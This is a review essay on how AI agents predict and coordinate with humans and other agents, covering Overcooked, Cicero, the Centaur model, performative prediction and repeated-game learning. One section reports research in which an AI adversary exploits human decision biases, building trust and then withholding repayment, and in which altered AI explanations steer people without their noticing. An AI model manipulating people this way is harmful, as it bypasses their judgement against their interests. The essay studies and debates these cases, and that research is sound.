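Overestimating an opponent in a zero-sum game is fairly harmless, because the opponent's mistakes only help the agent, but overestimating a partner can hurt the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that assumes the human will play perfectly expects a payoff of 3 but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 but gets 1 when the human errs.

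"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for delivering onion soup. Some agents trained by self-play, playing with copies of themselves. Others trained with a human model, a neural network that imitated people's moves in about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The self-play agents did extremely well with their own copies but much worse with a separate human model that stood in for real people.

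Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. They were ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best self-play method in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The advantage of training with the human model was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the agent's habits, which the fixed human model could not do.

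Later researchers tried to do without human data. One method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with many artificial partners, including partly trained versions that play badly. But the partners also have to vary in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person trying to make tomato soup with an agent trained by this method. The agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soups are worthless. All of its training partners had been trying to maximise the official score, so it had never played with one that preferred tomatoes. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. With 25 human users in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score above the average for people paired with an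 expert human.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found in a study with 40 people that training with varied, suboptimal partners also helps in games with humans. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a set of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with all of these versions as partners. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's moves.

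Seventy-three people played with the new agent and five rivals in two kitchens that it had never seen. It earned the highest scores, although four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also predicted people's movements better than chance and adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained artificial partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, but with a weaker one it chose the pot where it could be sure of finishing a soup. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training on many layouts might recover much of what self-play loses, and this result largely supports that. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the new agent with one trained with a human model, so human data might still help.

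### Cicero and human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's researchers built an agent called Cicero to play it with people, and published the results in 2022.

Earlier experiments with the game Diplomacy gave evidence that self-play would not be enough. An agent trained from scratch reached superhuman performance in a two-player version, but in the seven-player version without messages, the same approach produced a style of play incompatible with agents trained on human games. An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but not with seven players. There can be many equilibria with different customs about whom to support and when to retaliate, and an agent that has learned the wrong customs can't easily find allies.

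Pure imitation had a different weakness. An agent that only copies human players learns which moves tend to follow which messages. A rival could exploit this to get the agent out of Paris by thanking it for agreeing to leave, since human players who receive that message usually do leave.

Cicero's planning method combined imitation with calculation. Let h(a) be the probability that a model trained on human games gives to move a. Cicero predicted that players would choose a with a probability proportional to

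h(a) × exp(λ × u(a))

If h gives every move the same probability, the rule reduces to the quantal response formula. At λ = 0 the rule reproduces the imitation model, and at high λ it approaches a best response. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the second has a payoff 2 higher. At λ = 1, the probability of the second move rises to 45%, compared with 88% under ordinary quantal response. Cicero applied the rule repeatedly, recalculating each player's payoffs from its current predictions of the other players' moves. It then chose its own move based on those predictions and wrote messages to match its plans.

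In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. These results show that an agent can negotiate successfully with people while staying close to their conventions, but not how much of Cicero's success came from the planning rule and how much from good conversation.

### Centaur, a general model of human choice

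Cicero's human model worked only for Diplomacy. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one that works for any experiment a researcher can describe in words. They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what participants saw and each choice they made. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur.

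In the main test, Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and predicted the choices of the other 10%. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. This means that the average probability (geometric mean) given to a person's actual choice was about 0.64 for Centaur and about 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

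Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments it had not trained on. On a familiar task with a new story, it scored 0.51 and a specialised model scored 0.61 (lower is better). On a choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Centaur may be less useful for predicting software. In a test based on economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%.

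Critics have questioned both what Centaur learned and what it can be used for. For an agent that plans ahead, the most serious problem is that a model can predict a person's next choice well and still simulate a longer series of choices unrealistically. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but it may never switch if its own predictions are fed back to it as the person's past choices. When they ran Centaur this way, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. A negotiating agent that simulates ten rounds of a person's replies would rely on this kind of output.

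Other critics suspect that Centaur takes shortcuts. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even without a description of the task, apparently by using patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur largely ignored the order and still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models, though less well than with the correct instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks don't refute the general approach but are enough to "shift the burden of proof".

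*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) answers part of this criticism. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed different kinds of information from the text of 27 experiments. Removing the instructions accounted for about an eighth of the total loss in performance. Replacing what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders accounted for about three-quarters and pushed performance below chance. These models therefore don't rely on past choices alone. However, the below-chance results may partly reflect how unusual the altered text was, and Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur itself.

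The same study shows how much a model's performance depends on whether the situation is familiar. On new participants in known experiments, models with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, larger models did much better than small ones, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training. However, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur improved on its base model in new tasks.

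That later study applies more directly to agents built on ordinary chatbots. It tested language models on choices by 208,021 people and found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it slightly but consistently worse at predicting human choices. In the Qwen family, the gap has grown with each generation. An assistant is therefore likely to predict what a customer will do less accurately than the raw model it was trained from. Telling the models a person's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices.

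*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but doesn't explain the mechanisms of thought. This matters a lot to psychologists, but less to a buyer's agent that only needs a good forecast. It becomes a practical problem when the agent faces a situation unlike those in the data, because the agent has no mechanism to help it work out how its forecast should change.

### Using a model against the person

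An accurate model of a person can also help an agent act against them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a task, then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a chosen goal. Training against the network avoided the huge number of human trials that the adversary would have needed to learn from people directly. Finally, they let the adversary play with real people.

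In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a reward. The adversary was trained to make them prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It rewarded the target early on, until people had settled into choosing it, and then placed the other square's rewards on rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary's training against a model of people was essential to this result. In tests on that model, it drew 76% of choices to the target, compared with only 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm.

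A second adversary rearranged the timing of signals in an attention task and raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In the third experiment, a person could invest up to 20 units with the adversary in each of ten rounds. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

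Researchers have since applied the idea to AI advice. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. People were easy to influence and often noticed nothing wrong.

### When does this become manipulation?

Almost everyone accepts that an agent may sometimes use a model of human weakness. For example, a driverless car should expect a pedestrian who is looking at a phone to step into the road. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2021), a blog post about the experiments of the same name, argues that recommendation systems that ignore people's welfare have given such modelling an undeservedly bad reputation, and that a robot without it may be one that everyone trips over. On this view, the modelling should be judged by whether the agent's goal is good for the person. Dezfouli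 and colleagues likewise stress that their method can serve cooperative ends, as the equal-earnings version did.

Others object to exploiting a bias for any purpose, because they hold that influence should work by giving people reasons and that exploiting a bias treats them as a mechanism to operate. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* covers companies that do this for profit, but critics of government "nudges" have made a similar objection to well-meant influence. A seller's agent that predicts a human buyer is in a hurry can give them a real option by offering faster delivery at a higher price. It bypasses the buyer's judgement if it instead displays a false countdown because it predicts they will panic. The objection is harder to apply when a true statement works through a bias, as with an honest but very high opening price.

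A third position is that manipulation depends on concealment, so the test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. This test separates the experiments fairly well. People who knew where the adversary was hiding rewards would look there, and investors who knew that the selfish adversary would keep everything in the last round would stop investing by then. Investors who knew that the other version aimed at equal earnings would have little reason to invest differently. But disclosure doesn't remove every bias. People who know that an opening price is arbitrary still tend to move towards it, so a seller's agent could announce what it was doing and still profit.

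## When is past behaviour a sound guide to what another agent will do?

An agent that forecasts from past frequencies relies on four conditions. The counterpart's behaviour must be stationary, meaning that the rule behind it does not change over time. The agent must have enough observations from situations like the present one. The counterpart's incentives must be unchanged, and the forecast must not itself change what the counterpart does. The chair buyer can't be sure of any of these after watching ten concessions.

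### Stationary behaviour

A stationary rule can still produce different actions at different times. For example, if an agent cooperates in about 90% of rounds, tit-for-tat will cooperate with it at about the same rate. If the agent then starts defecting in every round, so will tit-for-tat, and the 90% figure will no longer predict its behaviour. Past frequencies therefore predict future ones only if the rule stays the same and the counterpart keeps meeting the same mix of situations. Some counterparts also keep to a pattern only until the agent relies on it.

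*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) offers a way to check part of this condition. It tests whether a player's record in a repeated game fits a particular mixed strategy, both in how often the player chooses each move and in whether the choices are independent from round to round. The test would therefore detect a player who cycles through the moves, which a simple count would miss. In a public dataset of people playing rock-paper-scissors, 61% of players had records consistent with choosing each move independently a third of the time. Some of them may still have had a pattern, because a mild bias is hard to distinguish from chance in a short record.

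### Enough relevant data

Ten concessions in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. Holding out only breaks even against a seller that concedes with probability 5/6 each round, but such a seller would still concede ten times in a row about 16% of the time. The probability of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at 17 concessions.

More data helps only if it comes from similar situations. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests how well methods fitted to one group of people predict another group's answers. Each person had said what sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. When the training and test data came from the same group, machine-learning methods predicted slightly better than economic theories of risk for most groups. For new groups, Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error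 that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. This ratio usually fell between 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard theory of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method.

The gap almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries. The flexible methods had more trouble with unfamiliar choices than with unfamiliar people. If negotiation works the same way, a model trained on thousands of chair deals may do well with a new chair seller but badly when the same seller offers a maintenance contract.

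### Changed incentives

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and one of them has cooperated in the first 99. A model that counts past actions, starting with one imaginary observation of each action, gives a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, that the player will cooperate in the last round. A model of the player's incentives predicts defection, because the partner can no longer retaliate. The counting model doesn't account for this change in incentives because none of its 99 observations comes from a last round.

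A strict incentive model would have wrongly predicted defection in all 99 rounds so far. If both players expect defection in round 100, they have no future cooperation to protect in round 99, so they should defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The incentive model is also wrong about the last round for many people. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, with a new random partner for each game. About 60% behaved much as the model predicts. At first they cooperated throughout, then they started to defect in the last round, and later in earlier rounds too. But 36 people, almost 40%, kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, including in round ten. They did so in at least 80% of their games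 from the seventh day onward, although they earned less than the others on every day after the first. Counting what such a player did in previous last rounds therefore predicts their next one correctly, where the incentive model does not.

An agent can use this forecast before the last round. The payoffs in the experiment were 7 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. Suppose the agent is in round nine and expects its partner to cooperate in that round. If the partner is one of the resilient cooperators, the agent earns 12 over the last two rounds by waiting until round ten to defect, and 10 by defecting at once. If the partner is going to defect in round ten anyway, the agent earns 8 by waiting and 10 by defecting at once. The agent should wait only if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to be a resilient cooperator.

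The experiment also shows that behaviour can become stationary after a period of learning. The typical round of first defection moved earlier during the first week and then stayed about the same. A count from the first few days would have overestimated cooperation late in the game, while one from the second week would have been fairly accurate for the rest of the month.

### The Lucas critique

Governments face a similar problem when they use records of past behaviour to choose a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models economists were using for this. These models predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the government's policy and parameters estimated from past data. The parameters summarise how people and firms make decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes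 these expectations, so it changes the parameters too. For example, past data linked higher inflation to lower unemployment, but Lucas rejected the models' implication that a government could use permanent inflation to keep unemployment low.

His discussion of consumer spending shows how the error arises. Suppose people spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. If L is the variance of lasting income and V is the variance of temporary income, a statistician who compares spending with total income will find that each extra pound of income goes with extra spending of

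0.9 × L / (L + V)

If three-quarters of the variation in income is lasting, spending rises by about 68p for each extra £1 of income. But if the government makes a one-off payment of £100, people who know that it is temporary will spend very little of it, rather than the £68 the government might expect. They still decide how much to spend in the same way, and the 68p was an accurate summary of the old data.

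Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters often improved them by giving old data less weight, which lets the estimates follow the parameters as they drift. But this doesn't show how the parameters would change under an untried policy. Lucas also thought that people usually adapt slowly, so an old relationship may hold for a while after a policy changes.

The same applies to the company buying chairs. Its records of sellers' concessions may come from a time when most buyers accepted after a few rounds. If the company now tells all its agents to wait for an eleventh concession, sellers that notice may stop conceding sooner. Forecasts based on the old records would then be wrong.

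### Forecasts that change behaviour

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Let θ stand for the parameters of the predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when someone acts on that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on outcome z. A prediction θ* is performatively stable if

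θ* = the value of θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over outcomes z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, the data that result from acting on θ* give the agent no reason to change it.

The usual way to look for a stable prediction is to act on the current model, collect the new data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable prediction if

ε < γ / β

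Here ε limits how far the outcomes shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable prediction by at most εβ/γ, which is below one if the condition holds. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

For example, suppose a buyer's offers depend on its forecast of the final price, and the final price averages £400 plus half the forecast. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1, and here it is 0.5. A buyer that starts with a forecast of £700 sees an average price of £750. If it then forecasts £750, it sees an average of £775, and with further retraining both the forecast and the average price approach £800. The £800 forecast is right on average, but the buyer would pay £50 less on average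 if it kept acting on its original £700 forecast, even though that forecast would be £50 too low.

Some situations have no stable prediction. Suppose drivers avoid a road, leaving it clear, when an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and otherwise crowd onto it and cause one. If the app is repeatedly retrained on the latest outcomes, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. A similar conflict between prediction and outcome arises in theorems about agents that try to predict one another.

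*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the prediction with the largest error once its effect on outcomes is counted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero will reach performative stability. In the traffic example, no single forecast is stable, so such an algorithm can only reach a stable mixture of forecasts on either side of 50%.

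Perdomo and colleagues assume that acting on the same model produces the same distribution of outcomes, however often the agent has used that model before. This assumption fails if, for example, a seller remembers earlier deals and adapts to them.

### Observed and assigned moves

A record of past negotiations can mislead an agent even if nothing has changed since. Suppose friendly buyers accept 90% of the time and hostile buyers 20% of the time, whatever the seller does. Sellers can usually tell them apart and concede more often to friendly buyers.

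| | Friendly buyers | Hostile buyers | Total accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller conceded | 72 of 80 accepted | 4 of 20 accepted | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Seller held firm | 18 of 20 accepted | 16 of 80 accepted | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Conceding has no effect on the acceptance rate, although it seems to more than double it. With equal numbers of friendly and hostile buyers, the acceptance rate would be 55% whether the seller always conceded or always held firm.

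The mistake can be expensive. Suppose the seller earns £50 from a deal if it holds firm and £30 if it concedes. Based on the records, it would expect to earn 0.76 × £30 = £22.80 per buyer by conceding and 0.34 × £50 = £17 by holding firm. In fact, conceding earns £16.50 and holding firm earns £27.50. If the agent switches to conceding every time, it will see that acceptance is lower than it expected, but its new records will contain no firm offers for comparison.

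*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) uses notation from causal inference to distinguish two probabilities. Let h be the history of the interaction, a the next move and Y the other person's response. P(Y | h, a) is the probability of a response in recorded cases where someone chose to make the move after that history. P(Y | h, do(a)) is its probability if the agent makes the move regardless of what would normally prompt it. An agent needs the second probability to choose a move, but a model trained on records estimates the first.

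The two are equal if the history includes everything that influenced both the choice of move and the response. In the example, an agent that could see which buyers were friendly would find the same acceptance rate within each group whether the seller conceded or not. The records must also describe the move precisely and include enough cases of it after similar histories. An agent that can't rely on its records to meet these conditions can choose some moves at random. If it tossed a coin to decide when to concede, about 55% of buyers would accept either way, and the agent would learn that conceding makes no difference.

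### How often do researchers test such forecasts?

Jiang and Wang audited 113 works published between 1999 and 2026, looking for experiments that tested forecasts of how real people would respond to a particular move. An experiment qualified if the system or the experimenter chose a move, a person responded to it, and the researchers compared that response with a forecast that took the move into account. In nine of the works, the main evaluation measured a person's response to an assigned move, but only two of those also scored a forecast of the response. One predicted how learners would respond to randomly chosen steps in a tutoring program. The other predicted how much people would trust a robot after randomly assigned demonstrations. None of the experiments in the 25 works on language models qualified.

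Most of the other works measured something easier. Forty scored whether the system achieved its goal, 32 predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 tested whether the system could infer what another agent currently thought or felt. The *Overcooked* study by Carroll and colleagues scored predictions of people's moves, but its human model took only the state of the kitchen as input, not what the agent was about to do.

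Jiang and Wang do not claim that language models lack this ability, or that their figures represent the whole field. Their search missed some relevant literature, and they found both qualifying studies only in a later search aimed at such cases. They also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample. One of them, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed every entry, and the other independently checked only the decisive cases. Outside the language-model works, they classified each work by its main evaluation, so they may have missed qualifying secondary experiments.

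One proposed experiment tests a model that predicts how a person will respond in a negotiation. At a chosen turn, the agent randomly either concedes an item or repeats its offer with a reason. Before the choice, the model predicts the chance that the person will accept after each move. Its predictions must be better than those of a model given only the conversation and those of a model given only each move's average acceptance rate. Even a model that passes might not improve the agent's decisions. In one tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses better led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.

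### Discounting old data

An agent that expects another agent to change can give old observations less weight. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* lists forgetting as one of five approaches to a changing opponent. The others are ignoring the change, preparing responses to particular types of opponent, learning new models, and modelling how the opponent reasons.

The simplest form of forgetting is a sliding window, which uses only the most recent observations. Another method multiplies the weight of every old observation by a discount factor, such as 0.9, after each round. The table compares these methods with a full count. The middle column assumes that a counterpart cooperates for 200 rounds and then defects in every round after that. The last column gives the typical error (one standard error) after 200 rounds with a counterpart that cooperates at random with a constant probability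 of one half.

| Method | Defections before forecast of cooperation falls below 50% | Typical error with an unchanging counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Count all rounds | 201 | 4 percentage points |
| Count the last 20 rounds | 11 | 11 percentage points |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 7 | 11 percentage points |

The best window depends on how often the counterpart changes. For one standard algorithm, *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) reports a window of 2√(T ln T / C) rounds, where T is the total number of rounds and C is the number of changes. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 166 rounds for one change and 53 for ten. The formula requires C, which an agent rarely knows in advance.

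*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses "belief inertia" for the way old observations delay an agent's response to a change. In one example, action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays 0 for about half the rounds and 1 after that. The agent usually picks the action with the higher average so far, but sometimes picks at random. After the change, B's average stays below A's until the agent has seen as many ones from B as it had seen zeros. If the agent explores more often, it collects the ones sooner, but it also collects more zeros before the change. Over T rounds, the agent earns at least T/8 less than it would by always choosing the better action, however often it explores.

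A sliding window reduces this inertia but forces the agent to keep relearning what it has forgotten. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that no choice of window avoids both problems for sliding-window UCB, a standard algorithm. Even with at most one change, its worst-case loss over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), while another known algorithm keeps the loss close to T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give losses of 10,000 and 1,000.

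### Detecting a change

An agent can instead keep all its data until it has evidence of a change, and then start again. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe a widely used method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). The agent needs a model f0 of the counterpart's old behaviour and a model f1 of what it might change to. After each observation x, it updates a score W, which starts at zero:

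new W = the larger of 0 and W + log(f1(x) / f0(x))

Observations that fit the new behaviour better raise the score W, and those that fit the old behaviour better lower it. The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose a seller normally concedes in 90% of rounds, and the agent is testing whether this has fallen to 50%. Each refusal adds log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61, and each concession subtracts about 0.59. With a threshold of 3, two refusals in a row trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 4, it takes three in a row, or a longer run of mostly refusals.

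A low threshold lets the agent detect changes quickly but causes more false alarms. If the agent accepts false alarms at a rate of α per round, the average delay in detecting a real change is roughly |log α| / D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence each observation adds after the change. The approximation is most accurate when false alarms are rare.

| Fall in the seller's concession rate | Delay with one false alarm per 100 rounds | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 rounds |
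|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 50% | 9 rounds | 14 rounds |
| From 90% to 80% | 104 rounds | 156 rounds |

Small changes take far longer to detect. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raises a false alarm at observation 112 if the threshold is 1.

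*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) applies a similar idea to opponents that switch between known policies. For each policy, the agent keeps a running error based on the difference between the actions it expects and those it sees, giving older errors less weight. In a game where another player switched policy every 100 steps, the agent earned more consistent rewards than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The method has difficulty with policies that choose actions almost uniformly at random, because almost any action fits them.

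Detecting how another agent currently behaves is least useful when that behaviour changes quickly. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that an agent needed several episodes to recognise how cooperative its opponent had become, by which time the opponent might have changed again. The agent may also have caused the change itself. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) tries to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions. When predictions are the cause, starting again with fresh data may only produce new predictions that cause more drift.

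Language-model agents vary in how they handle hidden changes. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of tools that could do the same job, then changed which group was reliable without telling them. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable group, but the most advanced models kept using it alongside the others.

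None of these methods helps if the first sign of a change is also the last move of the interaction. If a partner defects in round 100, the final round, there is no later round to respond in. If a chair seller walks away after ten concessions, the negotiation is already over.

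## Can agents that model each other all predict correctly?

When two agents are learning to predict each other, each one's learning changes the behaviour that the other is trying to predict. Economists have proved that such agents can still end up with accurate forecasts, but only if their initial beliefs are compatible in ways that are hard to arrange.

### The grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the main positive result in 1993. In their model, players repeat a game forever and see each other's moves. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts become accurate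 and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A short inequality explains why the forecasts improve. Suppose the prior gives the counterpart's true strategy a probability of w. Then for any history h,

(probability of h under the agent's beliefs) ≥ w × (probability of h under the true strategy)

If an agent gives the other agent's true strategy a prior probability of w, that strategy can never fit the history more than 1/w times as well as the agent's beliefs do. Each bad forecast tends to raise this ratio, so the agent can't make many. In a game with two actions, an agent that gave the truth a prior probability of one in a million will misjudge the probabilities by more than ten percentage points in at most about 690 rounds on average, even if the game never ends.

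An agent learns only about situations that arise. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, points out that a player can predict the path of play and still be wrong about what would happen off it. For example, two players who always cooperate may predict each other's moves perfectly while one wrongly believes the other would never forgive a defection.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's prior includes the strategy the other actually uses. Each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the other player's prior includes it. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Adding tit-for-tat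 to the strategies that each player considers possible breaks the example. An agent that thinks its partner may be playing tit-for-tat can have a reason to cooperate again after both have defected, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

An agent can't give positive probability to every strategy, because there are uncountably many. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that no forecasting method can predict every strategy accurately. For any rule that forecasts whether a seller will concede, there is a possible seller that refuses whenever the rule puts the chance of a concession above one half, and concedes otherwise. The rule's forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

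A prior therefore has to leave some strategies out, and the best response to the prior is often one of them. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each player's best response is then to show the side with the higher expected payoff on the evidence so far, and to switch when new evidence favours the other side. So neither player uses a fixed probability, although each is certain that the other does. Nachbar compares this to each player being sure that it is more sophisticated than its opponent.

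### Matching pennies with private payoffs

The difficulty extends beyond Bayesian learners. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describe a game of matching pennies played for snacks. If the coins match, B buys A an ice cream cone for two heads or a milk shake for two tails. If they don't match, A buys B a Coke when A shows heads or a bag of chips when A shows tails. Each player has fixed tastes that the other doesn't know.

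If the players were betting a dollar a round, both would know that the only equilibrium is for both to play each side half the time. Each could then predict the other's strategy, though not its next move. When they bet snacks instead, the equilibrium probabilities depend on tastes that the players would have to learn.

Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round, and that B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds. A predicts tails next and decides to play tails to match. But if B also predicts well, it foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same problem arises with any forecast that leads a player to a definite choice. The other player must foresee that choice and make a definite choice in reply, and no pair of definite choices suits them both. Both players can predict correctly only if at least one of them is about to randomise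 and the other knows this.

A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.45. B values a Coke at 1, buying a cone or a shake at −1, and chips at c. B is indifferent between heads (on the left) and tails (on the right) only if

0.45 × (−1) + 0.55 × c = 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (−1)

This requires c to be exactly 7/11, or about 0.636. If B likes chips slightly more than that, it will always play heads in this situation, and if it likes them slightly less, it will always play tails.

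B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. There are finitely many possible histories by any given round, so B can have only finitely many forecasts at that point, and each one requires an exact value of c. If c, B's taste for chips, could be any number in a range, the probability that it equals one of those values is zero. The probability is still zero across all rounds of an infinite game, because the set of required values is countable.

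Foster and Young's theorem extends this argument to players who care about the future. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives some probability to every action, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and only the player who receives the payoff knows the amount. The players may discount future payoffs at any rate and use any learning rule based on the moves they see. If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young define learning to predict as the average squared gap between a player's forecasts and the other player's true probabilities shrinking to zero, so a player can learn to predict and still make occasional bad forecasts.

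The proof shows that when the game is almost zero-sum, patient players cannot escape by following a predictable pattern and punishing deviations from it. Either player can secure a payoff close to zero by tossing a coin in every round. If both forecast accurately for a long time, neither can expect much more than zero, because one player's gain is the other's loss. But if one of them were about to make a predictable move, the other could expect more by winning that round and tossing coins afterwards. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties.

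The result is weaker for other games. If the random changes to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, prediction fails with positive probability in any finite game, but that probability may be very small. The theorem also requires players to optimise exactly. A player that treats two almost equal payoffs as a tie can randomise. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes a 2015 result by Noguchi that players who optimise only approximately and have carefully chosen priors approach equilibrium in games with perturbed payoffs.

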